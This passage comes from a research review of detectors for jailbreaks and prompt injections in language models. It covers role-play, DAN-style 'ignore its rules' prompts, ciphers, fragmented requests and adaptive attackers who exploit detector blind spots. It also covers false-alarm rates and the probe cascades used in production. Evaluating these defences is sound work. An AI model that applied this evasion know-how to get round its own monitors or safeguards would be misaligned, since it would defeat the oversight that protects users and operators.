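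Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant" to the start of every prompt. This raised the model's confidence on benign prompts more than on jailbreaks. The AUROC on Vicuna-13B rose to 0.937.

### Role-play and persuasion

A role-play prompt has fewer unusual features for an outlier detector to pick up, because its words and grammar are ordinary. The harmful request usually remains readable, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that the harm signal persists at the request's tokens. A harmful-region classifier should therefore work better on these prompts, provided it can detect the signal before the signal weakens near the end of the prompt.

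Results on in-the-wild prompts offer some support for the idea that personas suppress refusal more than they hide harm. HSF's average AUROC was 0.85 on these prompts, well above its 0.67 on suffixes, but HiddenDetect averaged only 0.59 and fell to 0.34 on Mistral.

LCF flagged 92 to 100 percent of DAN prompts and 62 to 100 percent of the softer role-play prompts, even though it had no harmful examples. This seems to contradict the expectation, but fluent text can be unusual in other ways. DAN prompts tell the model to ignore its rules and become someone else, and probably few of LCF's 200 ordinary instructions did anything similar.

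The test therefore shows that these jailbreaks differ from ordinary instructions, but not that they differ from harmless role-play. The detector might also flag a user who asks the model to play a pirate. Min and colleagues found that benign instructions did not work as a reference for emails or programming questions, so LCF needed new examples for each setting, and it would presumably need them for a storytelling service too.

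FrameShield, which looks for outliers only in how a prompt frames a request, targets fluent attacks such as role-play. To build its training data, Farzam and colleagues started from existing jailbreaks and benign prompts and had GPT-4.1 write variants that changed either the goal or the framing while keeping the other fixed. Adding the bare requests brought the total to 6,269 prompts.

The network that splits each activation into a goal vector and a framing vector learns to give similar goal vectors to prompts that share a goal, and similar framing vectors to prompts that share a framing. Its training also discourages overlap between the two vectors and requires that together they contain enough information to rebuild the activation.

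FrameShield collects the framing vectors of about 1,200 benign prompts and finds the main directions that together account for 80 percent of their variation. It discards those directions and measures how far a new prompt deviates along the remaining ones, each rescaled by its spread among benign prompts. The threshold is the 95th percentile of benign scores.

The separation of framing from goal is far from complete. On Llama-3-8B, framing explained 22 percent of the variation in the framing vectors, and the goal explained 18 percent. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allowed some overlap because not every goal makes sense in every framing. But the overlap means an unusual framing vector may partly reflect an unusual request.

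They compared two versions with JBShield, an earlier activation-based detector calibrated with jailbreak examples. The table shows accuracy on their own prompts for four of the eight models.

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, final layer | FrameShield, selected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

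The version with a selected layer beat JBShield on all eight models. However, it uses harmful prompts to choose the layer, so it isn't purely a one-class detector. The test prompts also came from the collection that Farzam and colleagues had built to train the network, which gave this version an advantage over JBShield.

FrameShield did worse on Llama-2 than its accuracy of 0.58 suggests. That accuracy and its F1 score of 0.70 together imply that benign prompts it correctly cleared made up only about 9 percent of the test. If half the prompts were benign, it flagged about four in five of them, though its threshold was meant to flag one in twenty. On the same assumption, the final-layer version on Llama-3 caught about two thirds of the jailbreaks and flagged roughly 4 percent of the benign prompts.

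In a second test, on the original jailbreaks, the final-layer version had an accuracy of 0.84 to 0.97. Farzam and colleagues compare this with other methods, including Llama Guard, which had an accuracy of 0.60 on the Llama-3 prompts. The comparison may not be fair, because the two methods may have been tested on different sets of prompts. Llama Guard's accuracy and its F1 score of 0.75 match what a test with only harmful prompts would produce, but such a test could not produce FrameShield's accuracy of 0.96 and F1 score of 0.86.

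Tests of role-play classifiers have a similar problem, since the test prompts may resemble the training data. Kadali and Papalexakis tested their layer-skipping defence on jailbreaks from an in-the-wild collection that was also the original source of the jailbreaks in their training set. Personas that circulate online often share whole passages, so success on this test is weak evidence that the defence would work against a newly written character.

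Persuasion is probably the hardest version of this problem, because the prompt has no persona and no strange instructions. A PAP prompt may read like a polite request from a researcher. Even MTK detected PAP less accurately than the other attacks in the table. Its AUROC, averaged over all four models, was 0.91 on PAP, 0.93 on both in-the-wild prompts and Zulu, and 0.96 on both GCG and DrAttack.

### Obfuscated prompts

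Obfuscation can make the text look strange, hide its meaning from the model, or both. An outlier detector mainly picks up the strangeness, whereas a harmful-region classifier depends on the model recovering the meaning.

The perplexity filter flags only unusually improbable text, so it can miss disguised requests that are predictable. Chen and colleagues tested Cipher, an attack that assigns the model a role and shows it examples of an encoding before giving it the encoded request. Cipher prompts follow a fixed format, so they were almost always more predictable than the benign ones, and the filter's AUROCs were between 0.007 and 0.027. A Mahalanobis detector could in principle catch these prompts, because it responds to deviations in either direction.

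Whether a disguised prompt looks unusual also depends on what the system normally handles. Min and colleagues inserted malicious code into emails and programming questions, and fitted LCF separately to each kind of text. LCF flagged every altered email on all four models. It flagged 43 percent of the altered programming questions on Llama-3, about 90 percent on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2, and 100 percent on the larger Qwen model. These were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, but a harmful request disguised as code would probably be just as hard to detect among a programmer's ordinary prompts.

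Fragmented requests were fairly easy to detect from activations. On DrAttack, which splits a request into fragments, HSF averaged 0.90 and MTK 0.96. SelfDefend, which has a GPT model judge the prompt's text, averaged 0.72 on DrAttack but 0.94 on GCG. The target model may have begun to put the fragments together, so that its activations reflected the whole request. But DrAttack prompts are also long and oddly structured, so the detectors could have recognized them by their form alone.

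On Zulu prompts, HSF's average AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. This makes sense if the models understood Zulu poorly and the classifier had learned from English. MTK's average of 0.93 is more surprising, because MTK relies on an attack coming close to plain harmful requests at some layer. Perhaps the models understood enough Zulu for that to happen. But the benign test prompts were mostly in English, so MTK may instead have been separating Zulu from English. Testing it on harmless Zulu prompts would show which explanation is right.

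*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) tested more directly how much a probe depends on the model's understanding. The probe looks for dangerous requests about subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. It averages its scores over 16-token windows, then averages the eight highest window scores, so that one alarming word can't decide the result.

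They encoded the text with five ciphers. One replaced each letter with a number, and another swapped neighbouring letters, which turns "harmless" into "ahmrelss". Llama-3.1-8B couldn't read the ciphers, and the probe's AUROC was about 0.60, not far above guessing. They then trained the model to use the ciphers but left the probe unchanged. The probe's AUROC rose to as much as 0.9885, close to its 0.999 on plain text.

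This is strong evidence that a probe can detect harm in an encoding it was not trained on, as long as the model can decode that encoding. After the extra training, the model apparently represented a decoded request much as it represented a plain one. He and colleagues were considering an attacker who uses a company's fine-tuning service to teach a model a secret code. A defender could keep using the same probe on the altered model without knowing the code.

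An ordinary obfuscated prompt is different, because the attacker can't train the model and has to rely on encodings the model has already learned. If the model can't decode the prompt at all, the probe will miss the request, but the model can't give a useful answer either. An encoding is more worrying if the model decodes it poorly at first but can decode it while answering, for instance by writing out the request in plain text. The activations at the end of the prompt might then contain little sign of harm, which would appear only during the answer.

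The cipher result doesn't settle that case, because the probe in He et al. scores whole exchanges, including the model's answer. Its AUROC of 0.9885 therefore doesn't show how much a detector could have learned from the prompt alone.

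## Attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs prompts to evade it. A detector that performs well against other attackers can still fail completely against an adaptive one.

### What the attacker knows and has to achieve

Adaptive attackers differ in how much they can see. The weakest attacker submits prompts and learns only whether the system answers or blocks them. A stronger attacker also sees the detector's score, and can therefore tell whether a change to the prompt helped even when the outcome stays the same. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) includes an attacker who sees the score. The strongest attacker has white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and the whole detector. Zhang and colleagues assume white-box access in their tests.

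Few people have white-box access to a commercial chatbot, but anyone can download an open model, and published papers describe most of these detectors in detail. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) notes that the location of a deployed monitor may become known. White-box tests are therefore a reasonable worst case.

A successful attack has to meet two conditions. The model must give a harmful answer, and the detector must not flag the prompt. Zhang and colleagues combine the two in an evasion success rate,

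$$\text{evasion success rate} = \text{ASR} \times (1 - \text{TPR}),$$

where ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of attacks that get a harmful answer from the model. Against their own detector, MTK, which follows a prompt's nearest neighbours across layers, the attack they chose for their main comparison had an ASR of 0.72 on Llama-2. MTK flagged 76 percent of the attack prompts, so the evasion success rate was 0.72 × 0.24, or about 0.17.

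The formula gives the true share of attacks that both jailbreak the model and escape the detector only if the detector catches successful and failed attacks equally often. Suppose 72 of 100 attacks jailbreak the model and 24 escape the detector. The true rate is 0.24 if all 24 jailbreak the model and zero if none do. Failed suffix attacks are probably easier to catch than successful ones, which is some reason to expect the higher figure. Measuring TPR only on attacks that jailbreak the model avoids this problem.

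### What each kind of detector leaves open

In the two-dimensional example, benign activations are centred on (0, 0) with standard deviations of 3 and 1, and harmful activations are centred on (0, 4) with a standard deviation of 1 in both dimensions. The table shows which positions $(a, b)$ each detector passes.

| Detector | Positions it passes |
|---|---|
| One-class, threshold 3 | An ellipse reaching 9 units to each side of the benign mean and 3 units above and below it |
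| Mean-difference rule, threshold 2 | Everything below height 2, however far to either side |
| Contrastive, threshold 0 | Everything below the curve $b = 2 + a^2/9$ |

The one-class detector accepts any prompt whose activations fall inside a limited region, whatever the prompt asks for. When activations have many dimensions, this region allows more movement than it seems to. In an ideal normal distribution with 1,024 dimensions, a threshold with a 1 percent false positive rate would be about 106 above the average squared Mahalanobis distance. An otherwise typical prompt could therefore move about ten standard deviations in a single direction before the detector flagged it.

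A linear harmful-region classifier has the opposite weakness. It passes any activation on the benign side of its boundary, even one unlike anything in the training data. Its score depends on one direction, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions an attacker can change the activation along the 4,095 orthogonal directions without changing the score.

The contrastive detector's boundary curves upwards because benign prompts vary more from side to side than harmful ones do. If a wrapper moved the plain harmful request from (0, 4) to (12, 4), the other two detectors would flag it. The contrastive detector would pass it because the new position is closer to the benign examples, relative to the spread of each group.

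No detector can close these gaps completely, because it has to let ordinary prompts through. To succeed, an attacker must make an activation look ordinary where the detector reads it, while still giving the model the information it needs for a harmful answer. A detector that reads one token at one layer covers very little of what the model has computed, and the model can still attend to the tokens of the original request while it writes its answer.

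### Tests by the developers of detectors

Zhang and colleagues tested four earlier detectors against attackers with full knowledge of each one. They set each detector's threshold to aim for a 5 percent false positive rate. HiddenDetect measures similarity to refusal words, and HSF is a small neural classifier on final-layer activations. SaP encloses the safe activations at one layer within several flat boundaries. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of known harmful prompts. These gradients describe how changes to the model's weights would affect a given answer.

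| Detector | Llama-2: ASR | Llama-2: TPR | Llama-2: evasion success | Vicuna: ASR | Vicuna: TPR | Vicuna: evasion success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| SaP | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| HSF | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| GradSafe | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| MTK | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

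The evasion success rate against the four earlier detectors averaged 0.60 on Llama-2 and 0.88 on Vicuna, where the detectors caught essentially none of the attacks. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.954 on Vicuna for suffix attacks that weren't designed to evade it, so its high score on ordinary attacks didn't predict its performance against an attacker who knew about it. SaP also failed even though it uses several boundaries, probably because they still leave a lot of room for evasion in a space with thousands of dimensions.

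None of the four is a plain one-class detector, so the comparison doesn't show whether outlier detection would have held up better. Earlier work gives little reason to expect that it would. According to *Revisiting JBShield*, Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that informed attackers could bypass activation-based defences, including Mahalanobis outlier detectors.

MTK's results are much better, but they are less certain than they appear in the table. Zhang and colleagues tried 27 versions of the attack against MTK on Llama-2 and calculated evasion success rates of at most 0.19. In one version, 38 percent of attacks jailbroke the model and 48 percent escaped the detector. The formula multiplies these two rates to get 0.18, but if every attack that jailbroke the model also escaped the detector, the true rate would have been 0.38.

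The TPRs for the type of attack in the table may also come from only about 21 attacks, although the paper describes a test set with 500. All nine are multiples of 1/21 after rounding, which would be very unlikely with 500 attacks. With 21, the TPR of 0.76 would mean that the detector caught 16, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.89.

Still, the 27 versions suggest that meeting one of the two conditions makes the other harder to meet. In the version that escaped MTK most often, 71 percent of the attacks got past the detector, but only 21 percent jailbroke the model. Several other versions never jailbroke it. A detector that forces this trade-off is useful even if an attacker can sometimes beat it.

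*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a detector of prompt injections, had mixed results. It uses two linear probes on the model's attention, which measures how much the last token draws on each part of the input. One probe estimates whether the input contains an injected instruction, and the other whether the model will follow it. BASIS blocks an input only when both scores are high. This avoids rejecting attacks that the model would have resisted anyway, but it also lets an input through if either score is low.

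| Test | Successful injections caught | Share of all attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 94.0% | 0.6% |
| Informed attack, worst case | 73.3% | 24.0% |
| Three other informed attacks | 100% | 0% |

The first column covers only injections that the model followed, so the share of all attacks that both worked and escaped detection is one minus that column, times the attack success rate (ASR). In the worst case, 45 of 50 attacks worked on the model and 12 of those escaped detection. The three perfect results are limited evidence of robustness, because each test used only 50 attacks on one model and one task. Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent. The attacks may also have been weak.

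It is still unclear whether probes that read the model's answer resist informed attackers better. Mitra reported mixed results for one such probe against these attackers, but Mitra's correction note lists them among the unsupported results.

### An independent test

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards, including a linear probe on middle-layer activations. They proposed no defence of their own, so they had less reason to favour one. The probe separated plain harmful prompts from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of 100 harmful prompts at the threshold they chose.

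The probe blocked none of 300 prompts from an informed attack on Vicuna. The highest score among them was −10.5, well below the probe's threshold of −5.2. On average, a request scored 66.4 points lower in its attacked version than in its plain version.

The attacker may not have needed to know about the probe, however. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested it on 100 prompts from a similar attack that took no account of any safeguard. The attack succeeded on 76 percent of requests without the probe and 75 percent with it. The probe's failure is therefore as much evidence that training on plain requests prepares a detector poorly for fluent jailbreaks as it is evidence that knowing about the probe helps an attacker.

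On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the same type of probe seemed to do better, blocking 48 of 100 attacked prompts. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the model without any safeguard, only 1 of those 48 requests succeeded, so the model would probably have refused nearly all of them anyway.

### Hard to optimise against, or robust?

MTK is awkward to attack because its score depends on ranks, which change in jumps. Suppose a prompt's nearest harmful neighbour is at a distance of 9.9 and its nearest benign one is at 10. The benign neighbour has rank 2 and keeps that rank until the prompt has moved far enough to reverse the order. Smaller changes don't affect the rank, so a gradient-based search gets no indication of which changes would help. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to test MTK with attacks that only approximate its score.

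This makes the search harder, but it doesn't remove the prompts the attacker is looking for. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which is about detecting attacks on image classifiers and similar systems, calls the general problem gradient masking, where an attack that can't optimise through a defence may fail and make the defence look robust when it isn't. A failed attack can mean that no evading prompt exists, that such prompts are rare, or that the method was bad at finding them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks could keep a jailbreak's activations among benign ones at every layer.

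*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* reports a test in which an attack on 20 prompts had to lower the detector's score below zero while staying within a fixed limit on how much it could change the input. None crossed the threshold, and the average score fell only from 3.681 to 3.675, so the attack had hardly any effect. The test shows that the detector withstood small changes of one kind, but it gives little idea of what a less restricted attacker could do.

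Testing a defence with a single attack can overstate its protection, even if that attack works well against other defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a guard model, a separate language model that classifies both the prompt and the answer. It cut the success rate of their first attack from 74 to 3 percent, far more than any other safeguard they tried. A second kind of attack, which made a thirtieth as many attempts, succeeded 19 percent of the time against the guard and 22 percent of the time with no safeguard. These two figures come from separate searches, so the comparison is rough, but the guard seems to have offered little protection against the second attack.

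A developer who had run only the first attack could truthfully have reported a 3 percent failure rate. This is the main reason to treat developers' tests of their own defences as weak evidence. Even careful, honest developers have limited time and usually know more about building their defence than about breaking it. They can also stop testing when their attacks fail, while an outside attacker has no reason to stop then.

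*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) chose an attack to suit each defence instead of running a standard one unchanged. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences tested, although the papers introducing those defences had reported rates near zero.

Each new detector can look strong in its developers' tests and then fail against attackers who know how it works. *Revisiting JBShield* reports that such attacks succeeded 46 percent of the time on average against a detector whose developers had reported no successes. Against the paper's own multi-layer outlier detector, they succeeded at most 7 percent of the time and took 13 times the effort. The 7 percent is encouraging, but it also comes from developers testing their own defence. It deserves less confidence than the 46 percent, because no number of failed attacks can rule out a weakness that a single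 success would prove.

Developers who have deployed probes are cautious about how well they withstand attackers who know the detector. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes that Google uses to monitor Gemini, say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Cunningham and colleagues concluded from their work at Anthropic that automated tests need to be supplemented by regular attacks from human testers. Those testers also found that bugs in the surrounding software could allow jailbreaks however good the classifiers were, a weakness that studying activations would not reveal.

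### Raising the attacker's cost

Even if no detector stops every informed attacker, a defender can make attacks take more time and resources and succeed less often. One way is to read several layers, so that an attacker has to make a prompt look ordinary at those layers simultaneously and still get a harmful answer. MTK's results are consistent with this idea, but Zhang and colleagues did not attack a single-layer version, so MTK's advantage could instead come from its ranks or its harmful examples.

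Another option is to combine detectors that use different information. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, an attack designed with knowledge of a single-layer probe reduced the share of prompt injections the probe caught from 100 to 48 percent at a 5 percent FPR. The same attack reduced the share caught by a separate text classifier only from 63 to 60 percent. A system with both would have kept much of its protection. But the attack targeted only the probe, and an attacker who knew about both detectors could try to evade both.

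How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether the two fail on the same prompts. Suppose that one lets through a share $a$ of attacks and the other a share $b$, and that their failures have a correlation of $r$. By the formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed use, the share that passes both is

$$ab + r\sqrt{ab(1-a)(1-b)}.$$

With two safeguards that each let through 20 percent, independent failures would leave 4 percent. A correlation of 0.6 would leave nearly 14 percent.

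Even this formula can be too optimistic, because it describes a fixed set of prompts and an attacker can search for new ones that pass the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six of their safeguards together, leaving out the guard model. The attack succeeded on 57 percent of requests, compared with 65 percent against the best of the six alone. The results for each safeguard alone had implied a success rate of 47 percent for the combination. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member, and the combined system of six refused most harmless prompts.

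If the system also checks the answer and blocks harmful text, the attacker has to disguise the answer as well as the request, while keeping the answer useful. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests checked both the prompt and the answer. Its results against the second attack show that this can still fail, but they don't show how much each check contributed.

Limits on repeated queries leave the detector unchanged but give the attacker fewer chances to learn from it. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test such limits, but their results give a rough idea of what a limit could achieve. Against the model without safeguards, their first attack made a median of 720 attempts per request and succeeded on 74 percent of requests, while the second made a median of 24 and succeeded on 22 percent. The attacks also differed in method, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole difference in success.

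Blocking users after a hundred suspicious prompts would seriously hamper an attack like the first but might never affect the second, which also got past the guard more often. Such a limit would do little against an attacker with copies of both the model and the detector, who can search in private and submit only the prompt that works. But if a commercial system's weights are secret, the attacker has to experiment on the live service or hope that prompts found on another model carry over. Each failed attempt on the live service gives the company a chance to notice the account and suspend it.

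## False alarms, thresholds and use in deployed systems

Most tests of jailbreak detectors use roughly as many attacks as benign prompts, but real traffic is almost entirely benign. Even a small false positive rate (FPR) can therefore produce many more false alarms than correct ones.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a system receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a 1 percent FPR, Llorente-Saguer's best direction caught 79.7 percent of plain harmful requests. Here it would catch 797 harmful prompts, but it would also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 benign ones. If a share $\pi$ of all prompts is harmful, the share of flags that are right is

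$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

| TPR | FPR | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.7% | 1% | 797 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 95% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 79.7% | 0.05% | 797 | 500 | 61% |

In a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, 99 percent of the flags in the first row would be correct. On real traffic, perfect detection would catch only 203 more harmful prompts than that row shows, while halving the false positive rate would remove almost 5,000 false alarms. The true share of harmful prompts is also uncertain. If only 10 in a million prompts were harmful, the same detector would catch about 8 of them and still raise 10,000 false alarms.

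Many published tests use too few benign prompts to set a strict threshold. Zhang and colleagues used 200 to set thresholds for a 5 percent false positive rate (FPR), which is enough for that rate. But one prompt in 200 is 0.5 percent, so 200 prompts can't locate the threshold for a 0.05 percent FPR. Even with 10,000 benign prompts, a detector with a true FPR of 0.05 percent would raise about five false alarms on average, and the count could range from one to ten by chance.

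### Where false alarms come from

One-class detectors tend to flag harmless prompts with new topics, languages or formats, as JailDAM did with medical questions. Harmful-region classifiers have more trouble with harmless prompts on safety-related topics.

Zhang and colleagues used OR-Bench to measure how often detectors flag safety-adjacent prompts. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5 percent of ordinary instructions, then tested it on 500 OR-Bench prompts and 500 suffix attacks. They also retrained the earlier detectors with OR-Bench prompts labelled as benign. The table shows results for six of the eight detectors. MTK has only one result because its reference bank always includes some safety-adjacent prompts.

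| Detector | Attacks caught | After retraining | OR-Bench prompts flagged | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 80% | 6% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 41% | 3% | 1% |
| HSF | 38% | 23% | 32% | 27% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 67% | 9% | 8% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 99% | 55% | 26% |
| MTK | n/a | 95% | n/a | 2% |

SelfDefend, which judges the prompt's text, flagged more than half of the OR-Bench prompts. Retraining halved its false alarms without reducing the number of attacks it caught. Every other detector caught fewer attacks after retraining, including the two not in the table. SaP's false alarm rate was already low, and retraining lowered it further, but the number of attacks it caught fell by almost half. This is probably because safety-adjacent prompts and attacks look alike in the features these detectors use, so a detector that learns to accept those prompts also accepts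 some attacks.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that MTK's advantage comes from how it represents prompts rather than from its extra training data. That is plausible, since similar data helped the other detectors much less. But the comparison doesn't include MTK without the safety-adjacent prompts in its bank, so it can't show how much those prompts help.

A detector can have a low overall false positive rate (FPR) and still flag many harmless prompts on safety-adjacent topics. If such prompts make up 1 percent of traffic and the detector flags 32 percent of them, they add only about 0.3 percentage points to the overall FPR, but the nurses, security engineers and crime writers who send them would find the system close to unusable.

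Training on more benign data from the relevant field doesn't fully prevent false alarms. He and colleagues point out that earlier weapons probes still raised them on expert conversations after training on many such conversations. Their probe averages the scores of the most suspicious passages and is also trained to avoid isolated spikes in benign conversations. At a 1 percent false positive rate, this design raised the true positive rate by about 36 percent relative to strong earlier probes. It still did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where every passage can look somewhat suspicious.

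### When traffic or attacks change

A one-class detector needs new benign examples whenever honest users start doing something new, for instance when a company adds file uploads or launches in another country. The defender can take these from recent traffic without labelling harmful prompts, but has to keep attacks out of the sample, or the detector will learn to treat them as normal. The detector can catch a new attack without an update if the attack looks unusual. Otherwise, the defender can't add the attack to the training data, which contains only benign examples, and has to accept more false alarms or measure something else about the prompt.

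When a harmful-region classifier misses an attack, the defender can add examples of that attack and retrain. New benign traffic causes false alarms only if it falls on the harmful side of the boundary, and the defender then adds it to the benign examples. A contrastive detector may need both kinds of update, though Hua and colleagues' detector learned to catch multi-turn attacks from only five to ten examples.

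Retraining on a new attack can also create false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic describes its classifiers for Fable 5 as smaller AI systems and doesn't specify whether any of them use activations, but the same trade-off would apply to a probe.

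### Cascades

A system that refuses every flagged prompt needs an extremely low false positive rate. A cascade can tolerate a higher rate in its first stage, where a probe that needs little compute screens everything, because a stronger classifier checks what the probe flags. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to passing a request up to a manager. The probe's false alarms use some extra computation but don't necessarily lead to refusals.

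If the probe costs $C_1$ per prompt, the classifier costs $C_2$ and the probe passes on a share $f$ of traffic, the average cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2.$$

Suppose the probe adds 0.1 percent to the compute needed to run the main model, and the classifier would add 25 percent if it ran on all traffic. If the probe sends 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, the two together add about 1.5 percent.

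The cascade can have just as large an effect on false alarms. In the example of a million prompts, a probe with a TPR of 95 percent and an FPR of 5 percent passes 50,900 prompts to the classifier. If the classifier then catches 95 percent of the harmful prompts it receives and wrongly flags 1 percent of the benign ones, the cascade catches about 900 harmful prompts and raises 500 false alarms. Nearly two thirds of the cascade's flags are correct, compared with 2 percent for the probe alone.

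That is optimistic, because the benign prompts that reach the second classifier resembled attacks closely enough for the probe to flag them. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 10 percent of them, only 15 percent of the cascade's flags would be correct. The cascade also misses any attack that gets past the probe, however good the second classifier is.

Cunningham and colleagues (2025) tested how little compute the first stage could use by comparing detectors that reuse the main model's activations with separate classifiers built from smaller language models. The main model was from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that human testers had used to get harmful answers from other Claude models. The study measured performance at FPRs between 0.1 and 10 percent, because higher rates would be of little practical use. The table gives each method's compute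 as a percentage of the main model's, and the figures for methods that reuse activations are partly illustrative.

| Method | Added cost | Performance compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than one costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
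| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | Similar to one costing 25% |

The moving-average probe scores each token, smooths the scores and keeps the highest result, so long prompts don't dilute the score as they do with a plain average.

This probe and the retrained layer each cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of performance when used as the first stage of a cascade. Some cascades even did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage removed more of the second's false alarms than of its correct detections. They warn that this advantage might disappear if attackers can reliably fool the first stage.

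### Anthropic's production system

Anthropic and Google have both described probes they developed for production use. Both companies train these probes on labelled harmful and benign examples, which makes the probes harmful-region classifiers. This approach suits safeguards that cover only a few subjects, such as weapons or cyberattacks, because a one-class detector would also flag unfamiliar prompts on any other subject.

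In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of Anthropic's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They count an attack as a serious jailbreak if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
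| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a combined score | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

When the probe escalates an exchange, the last system decides using a weighted average of the probe's score and a separate classifier's score. The probe and a text classifier shared fewer errors than two text classifiers did, which helps explain why combining them worked well. Of a million queries, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500, so the second stage clears more than 99 percent of what it receives. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1 percent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

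Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87 percent, from the 0.38 percent measured for the first version in 2025 to 0.05 percent for the final system. Compared with the 0.073 percent in the table, the fall is only about a third, and the cascade without a probe had a lower refusal rate than the final system. The main gain from the probe was an eightfold reduction in compute.

The evidence that it also improved security is weaker, because at the first system's rate, testers would have had about a 12 percent chance of finding at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts.

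The thresholds seem to have worked well on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the first two systems to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and both refused less than that in production. But when Azov and colleagues set thresholds mainly on exam questions, one detector's false positive rate rose to at least 40 times its target. Real conversations are evidently much more like what users will send than exam questions are.

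The 0.05 percent refusal rate is an average over all traffic, most of which probably has nothing to do with weapons. If 0.5 percent of queries concerned sensitive biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell among them, the system would refuse one in ten of those queries. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, but they don't report a refusal rate for scientists.

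### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are especially hard to avoid here because security professionals and ordinary programmers ask similar questions. The training data included ordinary traffic from one Google product, while the test used coding prompts from another. The table compares two linear probes, Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, and the probe they selected, which uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

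| Test prompts | Linear, plain average | Linear, moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary coding | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions | 11% | 17% | 7% | 14% |
| Security conversations | 8% | 75% | 11% | 20% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 14% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 14% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
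| Attacks in very long prompts | 99% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63% | 5% | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | 48% | 14% | 42% | 21% |

The very long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A plain average almost always missed attacks hidden in them, while the moving average caught nearly all of these attacks but flagged one in seven harmless long prompts. The selected probe avoided both problems without being trained on long prompts, which would have made training 22 times as expensive. It still missed many attacks that took several turns or used a story.

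To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted the FPR on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the share of attacks missed. This makes sense when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, each missed attack would count about 100 times as much as each false alarm. They weighted the FPR on harmless security questions only one twenty-fifth as heavily as the FPR on ordinary prompts, because they considered occasional mistakes there acceptable.

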